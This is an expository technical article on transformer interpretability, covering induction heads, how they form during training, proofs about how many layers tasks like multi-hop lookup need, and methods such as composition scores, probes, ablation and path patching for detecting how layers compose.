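Induction heads can also match more than one token. Suppose a text contains "Doctor Mira Voss" and "Aunt Mira Lund", and then "Aunt Mira" again. The basic circuit finds two matches for "Mira" and divides its attention between "Voss" and "Lund". If a first-layer head also copies the token two places back, the induction head can match "Aunt Mira" and favour "Lund".

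According to the essay, researchers use the term "induction head" for either a head that implements the mechanism described above or any head that attends to the right place and copies the right token on repeated random sequences. A head that passes this behavioural test may use a different mechanism and may do other things on ordinary text. This matters most when researchers identify induction heads in larger models only by their scores on the test.

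### The same behaviour with stored positions

Some transformers add a vector for each position to the residual stream at the start. Their heads can then copy positions as well as tokens, which allows the Q-composition version of induction mentioned in the previous section.

In the example about Mira Voss, a first-layer head at position 5 attends to the earlier "Mira" and copies its position, 1. The second-layer head needs to attend to the next position, 2. If position $n$ is stored as a point on a circle, for example at an angle of $10n$ degrees, the second-layer head can form its query by rotating the copied vector by 10 degrees. The query then matches the key of position 2, and the head copies "Voss" from there.

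Both versions need two layers and predict "Voss", but the first layer writes the information they need at different positions. It writes "Mira" at position 2 ("Voss") in the shifted-key version and a position number at position 5 in the stored-position version. Erasing the first layer's output at "Voss" would therefore break only the shifted-key version.

The models that Elhage and colleagues studied could not use stored positions in this way, because position information entered only the queries and keys, not the residual stream. In models without this restriction, correct predictions on repeated text are not enough to tell which version of the circuit the model uses.

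### How the circuit forms in training

Neither head is much use for induction without the other, because the induction head works by matching the copies that the previous-token head makes. In training, the ability to do induction often appears suddenly after a long period with little improvement.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then a third image from one of the same two classes. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to take the answer from the prompt. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the answer is 0.

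The model first learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen, which gave about 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose rapidly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. Singh and colleagues then removed the first layer's direct contribution to the trained model's output but kept its effect on the second layer. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, so nearly all of the first layer's useful contribution passed through the second.

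To find out why the improvement was sudden, they used a version of the model with a single second-layer head, held parts of the circuit in working order from the start of training, and let the model learn the rest.

| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Previous-token copying | Matching, copying the label | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
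| Copying the label | Previous-token copying, matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token copying, copying the label | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
| Previous-token copying, matching | Copying the label | Smooth decline |

The plateau disappeared, or nearly so, when only one part was left to learn. Singh and colleagues explain this with a product of three quantities. In a simplified version, suppose the model's output is $abc$, the target is 1, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Training then increases $a$ at a rate proportional to:

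$$(1 - abc)\,bc$$

If all three start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the rate is 0.9, or 90 times as high. Each part learns slowly until the others work, and then they all speed up together.

The experiment also showed that copying the label is nontrivial to learn, although earlier work had concentrated on the matching step. Adding more image classes slowed only the learning of matching, while adding more labels slowed only the learning of copying. Either change delayed the formation of the whole circuit.

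The full model had more heads than it needed. Several second-layer heads became induction heads, and the strongest reached about 98% accuracy on its own, but so did the others together without it. Three first-layer heads copied the previous token, and the connections between the two layers were many-to-many. The induction heads therefore depended on the first layer but contributed in parallel. Removing one head at a time would have made most of them look unimportant.

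### Why the parts develop in the right direction

A product of interacting parts explains the plateau, but not why training leaves it for an induction head. With two parts, the product is also positive when both are negative. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) offer an explanation in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained a simplified attention-only model on sequences in which each state determines fixed probabilities for the next. Almost all of the change came from two numbers, $\delta$, the strength of previous-token attention, and $\beta$, the strength of matching.

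In their analysis, small regularities in the data push both numbers upwards. For instance, a sequence is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so some attention to the previous state helps even before the model does any matching. Gibson and colleagues tested this by replacing the second-to-last state with a random one to remove the regularity. After this change, $\delta$ grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as the theory predicts for a number that can grow only through its interaction with $\beta$.

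Researchers agree less on how long formation takes. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved for a minimal task and a modified transformer that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. Only 3 of those dimensions accounted for the induction head, and its formation time grew with the square of the context length. In the simplified model of Gibson and colleagues, the time grows roughly as $N/\log N$ for a sequence of length $N$. Increasing the length from 256 to 512 tokens would make formation take four times as long under the first rule and about 1.8 times as long under the second. The two teams used different tasks and architectures, so neither formula is likely to hold for transformers in general.

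Studies of language-model training suggest that induction heads can appear suddenly without special data at that moment. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) identified the training samples that contributed most to forming induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the 100 steps around the transition. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that batch size and context size predict when the heads form, regardless of model size. Whether they form at all depends strongly on how often and how reliably pairs of tokens recur in the text.

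### Other circuits for learning from the prompt

Two layers can learn from a prompt without an induction head. Gibson and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer with MLPs and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Its training sequences came from a fixed set of $K$ Markov chains, each with 10 states and its own transition probabilities.

The model could predict the next state from counts taken over the prompt, or by identifying which chain had produced the prompt and using the table it had learned for that chain. Either method could use single states or pairs of neighbouring states, which gives four strategies. To trace the circuits, the researchers replaced the vector passing along one connection at a time with its average over many inputs and measured how much the prediction changed. They found a separate circuit for each strategy.

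| Strategy | How the circuit works |
|---|---|
| Count single states | First-layer attention averages the sequence, and the first MLP produces the prediction |
| Recognise the chain from single states | The MLPs combine the same average with the current state and recall a stored table |
| Count pairs | First-layer attention fetches the previous state, and a second-layer induction head matches and copies |
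| Recognise the chain from pairs | The first layer encodes each pair, second-layer attention averages the codes, and the second MLP recalls a stored table |

The circuit that counts pairs is a statistical version of the induction head. If the current state has occurred 20 times and state 7 followed it 5 times, the head spreads its attention over all 20 matches and gives state 7 a probability of about 25%.

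Gibson and colleagues call the circuit that recognises a chain from pairs a task recognition head. It also composes across layers, but its second attention layer spreads its attention widely instead of looking for matches. If $\lambda$ is the first layer's code for a pair of states, the average after $n$ steps is:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$$

The second MLP combines this average, called a task vector, with the current state. The code for each transition has to be nonlinear, because adding a vector for the earlier state to a vector for the later one would give ABABAB and AAABBB the same average, even though their transitions are very different. The first MLP provides the nonlinearity, so this circuit needs more than attention.

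To check that the task vector identifies the chain, the researchers took it from the model's run on a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it into the run on a sequence from another chain. The model then predicted according to the first chain's probabilities.

The circuit the model learned depended on the number of chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, it went from counting single states to recognising chains, while with more it suddenly formed an induction head. Near the threshold, models that differed only in their random starting weights either formed an induction head fairly early or did not form one within 50,000 training steps. Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold to a race between circuits. Slowing the learning of previous-token attention roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the second MLP the chain's identity raised it tenfold.

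With between about 94 and 7,000 chains, the model first used an induction head, then switched to recognising chains after enough further training. Above about 7,000, it should keep the induction head indefinitely because it cannot store and retrieve that many tables. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation from how long the switch took with fewer chains, and a second method gave about 5,000.

A task recognition circuit can also handle chains it has never seen. Gibson and colleagues found that, in a reduced model that could not form an induction head, the circuit's predictions on new chains were close to the best possible. This required many training chains and a task vector that could hold about 100 numbers, one for each possible transition between 10 states. A two-layer model can therefore learn to predict from pairs either by matching individual tokens or by summarising the whole sequence,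 and accurate predictions alone do not show which it has learned.

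## Which tasks need layers in sequence

Trained models use two attention layers for induction, but a single layer might solve the task another way. A proof that rules this out has to cover every one-layer transformer up to a certain size.

The number of steps in a task's description does not determine how many layers a transformer needs, because the model may reach the answer in far fewer layers than there are steps. For example, a light switch that starts off and is flipped 37 times ends up on. A person can work this out by following every flip or by noticing that 37 is odd. Theorists therefore ask how few layers are enough, and how much wider a model with fewer layers would have to be.

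### Why one layer is not enough for induction

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) turned the question into a communication problem between Alice and Bob.

Alice has a string of $k$ bits. Bob has a number between 1 and $k$ and wants to know the bit at that place in Alice's string. Alice can send him one message, but she doesn't know his number, so her message must contain at least $k$ bits. If it were shorter, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them at a place where they differ.

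Now suppose that a one-layer transformer can do induction. Alice and Bob write an input for it together, with Alice's bits at every second position. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants, a 0 before each of the others, and another question mark at the end. If Alice has 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third bit, the input is as follows, with Alice's bits in bold:

0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?

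The input has $n = 2k + 1$ tokens. The induction task is to predict the token after the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

At the last position, each attention head computes a weighted average over all tokens. This average splits into Alice's part and Bob's part:

$$\text{output} = \frac{S_A + S_B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

Here $Z_A$ is the sum of the exponentiated attention scores of Alice's tokens, and $S_A$ is the sum of their value vectors, each multiplied by its token's exponentiated score. $S_B$ and $Z_B$ are the same sums for Bob's tokens. In the first layer, each score depends only on the token, its position and the final question mark, so Alice can calculate $S_A$ and $Z_A$ without knowing what Bob wrote. She sends him $S_A/Z_A$ and $\log Z_A$, and he uses them to calculate the model's output, which gives him his bit.

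If the model has $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits of precision, Alice's message contains at most $Chmp$ bits, where $C$ is a constant. It has to contain at least $k$ bits, so:

$$hmp \geq \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

With one layer, the number of heads $h$, the dimension $m$ and the precision $p$ must satisfy $hmp = \Omega(n)$, so the layer's size must grow at least in proportion to the input length $n$. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to $\log n$ (as long as the vocabulary is no larger than $n$). Going from a thousand tokens to a million raises the one-layer bound a thousandfold but only doubles $\log n$.

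The argument fails for a second layer because the first layer can copy Bob's symbols to Alice's positions, so Alice can no longer calculate her part of the sums alone. The previous-token head in an induction circuit also copies information from one position to another.

The theorem describes how the required model size grows with input length, so it may be of little use for judging a particular model. A layer with 12 heads of 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers can deliver about 12,000 bits to one position, and the proof requires only about 1,000 bits for an input of about 2,000 tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues were large enough for this three-symbol version of induction. The evidence that one-layer models don't learn it in practice comes from experiments. Sanford and colleagues cite earlier work in which one-layer transformers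 were hard to train on induction and two-layer ones learned it.

Similar arguments show that one layer is also limited on other tasks. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) showed that a single layer cannot reliably compose two functions, such as finding a person's mother and then her birthplace, once the number of possible inputs exceeds the layer's parameters. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) lists a one-layer limit for checking whether brackets match.

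However, a more complicated rule doesn't always need more layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for induction heads that match any number of tokens, where an earlier construction used three.

### Eight hops in five layers

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) shows that a chain of $k$ lookups does not need about $k$ layers, even though each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. The paper's task repeats induction $k$ times, starting each hop from the token that the previous one reached.

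For example, this sequence has 17 tokens:

H I G H F G E F D E C D B C A B A

The last token is A, at position 17. The previous A is at position 15, so the first hop leads to B at position 16. The previous B is at position 13, so the second hop leads to C at position 14. After eight hops, the model should arrive at I, at position 2. If it made one hop per layer, it would need nine layers, because the first layer has to copy each previous token before any hop is possible.

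Pointer doubling is faster because all positions look up their targets at the same time. The first layer copies previous tokens, and the second finds each position's 1-hop target. In the third layer, each position attends to its 1-hop target and copies that target's own 1-hop target, which is two hops from the attending position. The fourth layer does the same with 2-hop targets, and the fifth with 4-hop targets.

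| Position | Token | 1 hop (layer 2) | 2 hops (layer 3) | 4 hops (layer 4) | 8 hops (layer 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | A | 16 | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| 16 | B | 14 | 12 | 8 | – |
| 14 | C | 12 | 10 | 6 | – |
| 12 | D | 10 | 8 | 4 | – |
| 10 | E | 8 | 6 | 2 | – |
| 8 | F | 6 | 4 | – | – |
| 6 | G | 4 | 2 | – | – |
| 4 | H | 2 | – | – | – |

In the last step, position 17 attends to position 10, its 4-hop target. It can copy the answer from there only because earlier layers have already found position 10's own 4-hop target, position 2. The computation is composed, since each layer uses what the previous one wrote, but eight hops take five layers instead of nine, and sixteen would take six.

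### What is proved about logarithmic depth

Sanford and colleagues state that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops, with one head per layer and a fixed number of dimensions. This half of the result is a construction and does not depend on a conjecture. The formula is right for powers of two, but for other values the recurrence in the proof appears to be one layer short. For three hops, the formula gives three layers, but the 2-hop targets are ready only at the end of layer 3, so the third hop needs a fourth layer. Rounding up instead of down would correct this and keep the growth logarithmic.

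The other half, that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$, depends on a conjecture about parallel computing. Suppose many computers each hold a small part of a graph and exchange messages in rounds. The conjecture is that they need a number of rounds at least proportional to $\log N$ to tell one cycle of $N$ nodes from two cycles of $N/2$ nodes.

Sanford and colleagues proved that such computers can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its layers. They wrote a graph with $k$ nodes as a sequence in which every two hops move along one edge. If the graph has two cycles, $k$ hops return to the start, but if it has only one, they end on the opposite side. A transformer that made $k$ hops in too few layers would therefore solve the cycle problem faster than the conjecture allows. The argument applies to models that are narrow compared with $k$,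 on inputs much longer than $k$. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) uses the same conjecture to extend the limit to other graph problems.

Sanford and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks of up to 16 hops, using random sequences of 100 tokens drawn from four symbols. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for up to 8, and six for up to 16. Three layers worked for 1 and 2 hops but not for 3, which fits rounding up the base-2 logarithm of the number of hops.

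The trained models also seem to use doubling. In the construction, layers 2 to 6 attend to targets 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops away. On one 16-hop input, heads in the corresponding layers of a six-layer model attended mostly to targets 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away. Attention patterns do not prove that the model uses what it attends to, and the researchers call this comparison only suggestive.

### Shortcuts for step-by-step processes

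Doubling also works for tasks other than following pointers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies processes with a fixed number of states, in which each input changes the state according to a fixed rule. A transformer could process one input per layer, but it would then need as many layers as inputs. The paper defines a shortcut as a solution in which the number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input.

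The simplest example is parity, which asks whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. As with the light switch, a 1 flips the state and a 0 leaves it alone. One layer is enough. An attention head that gives equal weight to every position computes the proportion of 1s. If the proportion is 0.7 at the tenth position, there have been seven 1s, and the MLP only has to classify 7 as odd. The MLP uses the head's output, but both are in the same layer.

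Counting works for parity because the order of the flips doesn't matter. If order matters, a model can still combine changes before it knows the state they apply to. For example, "move left, then move right" is a single change, and a model can combine it with the change from the next pair. Each round doubles the number of inputs each combined change covers, so 100 inputs take about seven rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that every process with a fixed number of states has a shortcut of this logarithmic depth.

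Many of these processes need only a fixed number of layers, whatever the input length. Tracking five objects as they change places arbitrarily probably needs a number that grows with the input. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates why such limits arise. In one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can compute only what a certain type of shallow circuit can, a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Most researchers believe this class excludes the five-object task, but nobody has proved it. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that logarithmic depth is enough even for very simple, regular transformer designs, and reports that the depth required in theory closely matches the depth at which training succeeds.

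In 2022, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such processes, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every process, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. But the harder processes needed more layers, and training was unstable.

Accuracy fell when the test sequences differed from the training data. On parity, the models did worse when the proportion of 1s changed, and much worse on longer sequences. This would be explained if the models were counting the 1s. A random sequence of 100 bits almost never has more than 70 ones, so the MLP has no chance to learn whether 85 is odd or even. Accuracy did depend on the number of 1s, which supports this explanation. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training improved accuracy on longer sequences but did not solve the problem. Models that wrote down each state before computing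 the next, with attention biased towards recent tokens, remained accurate on longer inputs.

### Tasks that need a layer for every step

Doubling requires earlier positions to prepare partial results before the final position needs them. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) introduces a task that prevents this. The task is a chain of lookups in which every lookup after the first depends on both the previous result and an extra number, and the extra numbers come only at the end of the prompt. In a decoder, the type of transformer behind current language models, earlier positions cannot read later ones, so they cannot tell which entries to combine. Preparing a result for every possible extra number would take too much space.

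Chen and colleagues proved that a model with $L+1$ layers can solve $L$ such steps with a size that grows only as a power of $\log n$, while a model with $L$ layers needs a size that grows as a power of $n$. This was the first such limit for transformers with several layers to be proved without relying on a conjecture. An encoder, in which every position can read every other, needs only about $\log L$ layers for the same task. Whether a task allows doubling therefore depends on both the number of steps and the order in which information arrives.

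The bound is far too weak to constrain real models. It rules out $L$ layers only if the product of heads, dimensions and precision is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$. With a million tokens ($n = 10^6$), this limit is about 2.4 for one layer and 1.06 for two. The bound also doesn't carry over to ordinary chains of lookups without extra numbers. Whether a similar bound holds for them seems to be an open question, according to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025).

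*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves that a transformer with $k$ layers can recognise strings with exactly $k$ alternating blocks of a's and b's, but one with $k-1$ layers cannot. For example, "aabbba" has three blocks, so itYields a task that needs three layers. Each additional block requires another layer, even though the order of the input is simple. The proof doesn't rely on any conjecture, and it covers transformers that use the same weights for inputs of every length, round most numbers to a fixed precision and have no position information. A related result covers common ways of encoding position.

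A layer in these models can only count, and a single count gives almost no information about order. A second layer can count the positions at which an earlier count met some condition. For example, two layers can check brackets. The first compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to each position, and the second checks that closing brackets never outnumbered opening ones. Each additional block needs another such count.

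Yang and colleagues tested the theory on a version of the task in which the model predicts which symbols can come next. In this version, a model should be able to handle up to two more blocks than it has layers. One-layer models were completely correct on 100% of strings with three blocks but only 22% with four, and four-layer models on 100% with six and 49% with seven. Models with enough layers usually also worked on strings up to about twice as long as those in training, so a solution with few layers can work on longer inputs, although the parity models failed on them. The deepest models matched the theory less closely. With ten layers, accuracy on twelve blocks was 62%, although ten layers should be enough in theory.

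Graph search combines both patterns. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies models that explore a graph one written move at a time and backtrack at dead ends. In a dense graph with $N$ nodes, a one-layer model needs a size that grows as $N^2$ just to choose the next move, while a two-layer model can carry out the whole search with a size proportional to $N \log N$. More layers let the model look further ahead before it moves. With $k \ge 3$ layers, it can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, which is 5 steps for five layers and 9 for six.

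### What a correct answer reveals about layers

If a model answers an 8-hop question correctly, it may have used nine layers with one hop each, or five with doubling. A wide model may have needed fewer. In experiments by Sanford and colleagues, doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer. Their smaller models already had 128 dimensions for inputs of only 100 tokens, so they may have been able to collect much of the input at one position and compute the answer there with an MLP. With only four symbols, a model also has a fair chance of guessing any single answer.

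High accuracy is better evidence that layers work in sequence if the inputs are new, varied and long compared with the model's width. A lower bound can then show that no model of that size with fewer layers could do as well, so at least some layers must work in sequence. The bound gives only a minimum, because the model may use more layers than it needs. For ordinary chains of hops, even this minimum depends on a conjecture.

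This applies only when the model answers without writing out its reasoning. Each written token allows another pass through all the layers, and a one-layer transformer can make $k$ hops if it writes roughly $k$ intermediate tokens. A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model has too few layers, because training may fail to find a solution that the layers could represent, as with the ten-layer models on twelve blocks.

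A correct answer also doesn't show which intermediate results the model computed. In the 8-hop example, the last position receives B, C, E and finally I, but never D, F, G or H, which are also steps in the chain. A researcher who looked for every step there would find only three of the seven intermediate answers, even though each of the five layers depends on the one before.

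## How composition is detected

Researchers have to examine a model's internal computation to learn which layers use which results. They can calculate from the weights whether one component can read what another writes, and use a readout to check what information the residual stream contains at a given layer. But to find out whether a behaviour depends on that information, they have to change it and run the rest of the model.

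### Composition scores

To measure how strongly a later head reads what an earlier head writes, Elhage and colleagues multiply the two heads' matrices and divide by the size of each. The key, query and value routes each have their own score:

$$C_K = \frac{\lVert W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W^2_{QK} \rVert_F \lVert W^1_{OV} \rVert_F} \qquad C_Q = \frac{\lVert (W^2_{QK})^{\top} W^1_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W^2_{QK} \rVert_F \lVert W^1_{OV} \rVert_F} \qquad C_V = \frac{\lVert W^2_{OV} W^1_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W^2_{OV} \rVert_F \lVert W^1_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

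The Frobenius norm of a matrix $M$, written $\lVert M \rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The Q score needs a transpose because $W_{QK}$ takes the query on its left and the key on its right.

The scores are easiest to understand when each matrix has rank one. Suppose the earlier head reads along a direction $a$ and writes along a direction $u$, so $W^1_{OV} = u a^{\top}$. The later head reads its query along $q$ and its key along $k$, so $W^2_{QK} = q k^{\top}$. Their product is:

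$$q k^{\top} u a^{\top} = (k \cdot u)\, q a^{\top}$$

Dividing by the two norms cancels the lengths of $q$ and $a$:

$$C_K = \frac{|k \cdot u|}{\lVert k \rVert \lVert u \rVert}$$

The score is the overlap between the direction the earlier head writes along and the direction the later head's key reads along. If the earlier head writes along $(1, 0, 0)$ and the later head's key reads along $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the score is 0.6. If the two directions are perpendicular, the score is 0.

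Unrelated directions also overlap slightly. Let $k$ be the first axis of a $d$-dimensional stream and $u$ a random direction of length 1. Their overlap is $u_1$, the first coordinate of $u$. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so the average of $u_1^2$ is $1/d$. A typical score by chance is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.036 in a 768-dimensional stream.

Matrices with many directions have the same chance level. If $W^1$ writes along directions $u_j$ with strengths $t_j$, and $W^2$ reads along directions $v_i$ with strengths $s_i$, then:

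$$\lVert W^2 W^1 \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} s_i^2\, t_j^2\, (v_i \cdot u_j)^2$$

For unrelated matrices, each squared overlap again averages $1/d$, so the sum averages $\lVert W^2 \rVert_F^2 \lVert W^1 \rVert_F^2 / d$. Elhage and colleagues estimated this baseline by measuring random matrices of the same shapes and subtracted it from their scores.

### The error in the 2021 diagram

The composition diagram that Elhage and colleagues published in 2021 contained a mistake caused by a bug in the software library they had written to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices. Swapping two matrices in a product does not change its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) or its nonzero eigenvalues, but it can change its Frobenius norm. The library used the swap to compute all three.

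In the rank-one example, the correct product, $q k^{\top} u a^{\top}$, has a norm proportional to $|k \cdot u|$. Moving $q$ to the end gives $k^{\top} u a^{\top} q$, which is the single number $(k \cdot u)(a \cdot q)$, so the result also depends on whether the earlier head reads from the same direction as the later head's query.

Suppose two pairs of heads, with all directions of length 1, both have a true score of 0.6. If $a \cdot q$ is 0.9 in one pair and 0.05 in the other, the faulty calculation gives 0.54 and 0.03. Induction resembles the first pair, because the previous-token head and the induction head's query both read a token's identity, though at different positions. The library's scores therefore showed the composition that induction needs and hid most of the rest.

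In the original diagram, only one first-layer head seemed to compose significantly with the second layer. The corrected diagram still showed strong K-composition with this head, but it also showed other connections, including those from the head that attends to the last several tokens. The model's composition was therefore more complicated than the team had first reported. The error affected only this diagram, so the eigenvalue tests of the induction heads still stand.

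### Channels that raw scores miss

A strong connection between two heads may barely raise the raw score if it uses only a small part of each head. Suppose two heads in a 768-dimensional stream each use 64 equally strong directions. If one direction that the first head writes is identical to one that the second head reads, and the others are unrelated, the score rises only from about 0.036 to 0.039.

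*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) measured composition scores between heads in GPT-2 Small that were already known to interact. Earlier research had identified a chain of heads that completes sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A duplicate-token head detects that "John" has occurred before and passes this to inhibition heads through their values. The inhibition heads then change the query of a mover head, so that it attends less to "John" and copies "Mary". The composition scores between these heads were not reliably higher than those of random heads.

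The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one parts:

$$W^1_{OV} = \sum_{j=1}^{64} t_j\, u_j a_j^{\top}$$

Each part reads along one direction and writes along another, and can have its own composition score. In the example with one shared direction, the part that writes along that direction scores 0.125, more than three times the chance level.

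In GPT-2 Small, one of the 64 parts of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's connection to the mover head. The other inhibition heads also had one or two dominant parts. The duplicate-token head connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two parts.

High scores do not prove that the model uses these channels, so the researchers removed the highest-scoring part of one head at a time. They measured the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing a single part usually reduced this difference by 7–14%, although removing it from one of the four inhibition heads had little effect.

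Another experiment replaced an inhibition head's whole output with vectors along its dominant direction. Pushing the vector one way made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and pushing it the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was the right answer. The channel therefore carries a position in the list of names, not the names themselves.

The method found low-dimensional channels for query and value composition, but not for the key composition between previous-token and induction heads. This may be because a previous-token head has to copy the identity of any token in the vocabulary, which probably takes many directions. Failing to find a narrow channel is therefore weak evidence against composition.

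Raw scores can still be informative when averaged over many heads. In the five Pythia models studied in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, heads with an induction attention pattern had stronger K-composition with previous-token heads in earlier layers than other heads in the same layers did. But a score based only on weights leaves out the attention pattern on a particular text and the MLPs between the two heads, so it can only show that a connection is possible.

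### Probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover information from the residual stream. A linear probe learns a matrix $P$ and a vector $b$ from labelled examples, so that $\mathrm{softmax}(Ph + b)$ predicts the label for a residual stream vector $h$. For example, a probe could learn to identify the previous token from the residual stream at the current token.

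The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer $\ell$, usually after the final normalization:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer.

Neither method shows that later layers use what it finds. In the text "Mira Voss laughed because Mira", the previous-token head writes a copy of "laughed" at the position of "because". A probe could recover this copy, but the induction head does not need it, because that head attends to the position that holds a copy of "Mira". A probe with its own hidden layer can even compute something the model never did. If the stream contains two bits separately, such a probe can be trained to detect whether they are equal, even if no part of the model compares them.

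The logit lens can also miss information that later layers use. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding matrix mostly interacts with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. An intermediate result stored in other dimensions has almost no effect on the logits until a later component maps it into the dimensions that the unembedding matrix uses.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives an example of information that is present but makes little difference. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model should predict the target. The researchers varied how common the words were and isolated information about word frequency in 12 to 32 dimensions of the stream.

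They then replaced the stream at the last position with the stream from another prompt. In the four larger models, the prediction switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. It made almost no difference whether the two prompts used equally common words, which suggests that later layers processed them the same way.

With the logit lens, predictions settled at 78–90% of the model's depth for rare words and at 61–72% for common ones. Rare words also settled later with the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer. These results show when an answer becomes readable, but not which layers depend on each other to produce it.

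### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's output to see whether the behaviour persists. Researchers can replace the output with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input (resampling). Zeros are the simplest choice, but they can put the residual stream in a state that never occurs in normal use.

The values used to replace removed connections can greatly change the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a test on Pythia-410M that restored a group of connections to a stripped-down circuit. This raised accuracy by 45 percentage points when the connections still left out carried resampled values, 36 points when they carried averages, and only 0.1 points when they carried zeros. With zeros, the model was close to failing altogether, so there was little left to measure.

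Activation patching is a more targeted form of resampling that uses a pair of related inputs. Suppose the clean text is "Mira Voss laughed because Mira" and the corrupted one is "Nora Voss laughed because Mira". Researchers run the model on both texts and save its activations. They then rerun it on one text, replacing a single activation with the one saved from the other.

Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the original activation was necessary. If researchers replace the previous-token head's output at "Voss" with its output from the corrupted run, the name copied to that position becomes "Nora". The induction head's query for "Mira" then has no match, and its attention to "Voss" falls from 92% to 17% in the simplified circuit from the section on induction heads.

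Patching in the other direction tests whether the activation is sufficient. If the model receives the corrupted text but the copy at "Voss" is changed back to "Mira", the attention should return to 92%. The activation is sufficient only if the rest of the circuit still works. For instance, restoring the copy would not help if the corrupted text also ended in another name.

Patching every connection is slow in a model with many components. In one study, the graph of Pythia-410M had 80,581 connections, and extracting 75 circuits from five models took about 736 hours of GPU time. Some methods therefore use gradients, which measure the effect of a small change, to estimate the effect of each patch.

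Elhage and colleagues point out that gradient-based detection could fail on induction heads. If a head puts a fraction $p$ of its attention on a position, that attention changes at a rate of $p(1-p)$ with respect to the position's score. At 99.9% attention, the rate is about 0.001, so the key appears to barely matter, even though removing the match would redirect the head entirely.

### Cutting one route between two heads

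Activation patching changes a head's output for every later component. If the model's answer changes, the induction head may have used that output, but an MLP may have used it, or it may have affected the logits directly. Path patching isolates one connection by changing what a chosen component receives from the head and leaving the other paths unchanged.

Let $a_j$ be the earlier head's normal output at position $j$, and $\tilde{a}_j$ its output on another text. To change only the key route, researchers compute the later head's inputs as follows:

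$$q_i = W_Q h_i \qquad k_j = W_K (h_j - a_j + \tilde{a}_j) \qquad v_j = W_V h_j$$

The query and value still come from the normal stream. To test the query or value route, the replacement goes into the formula for $q_i$ or $v_j$ instead. Any layers between the two heads must keep their normal outputs, since the change could otherwise reach the later head through them. Everything after the later head runs as usual.

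The table shows the expected results for the simplified induction circuit. The replacement outputs come from an unrelated text because outputs from "Nora Voss laughed because Mira" would leave the copy at the last position unchanged, so they could not test the query route.

| Route changed | Attention from the second "Mira" to "Voss" | Prediction of "Voss" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | Strong |
| Query | 92% | Unchanged |
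| Key | 17% | Mostly lost |
| Value | 92% | Nearly unchanged |

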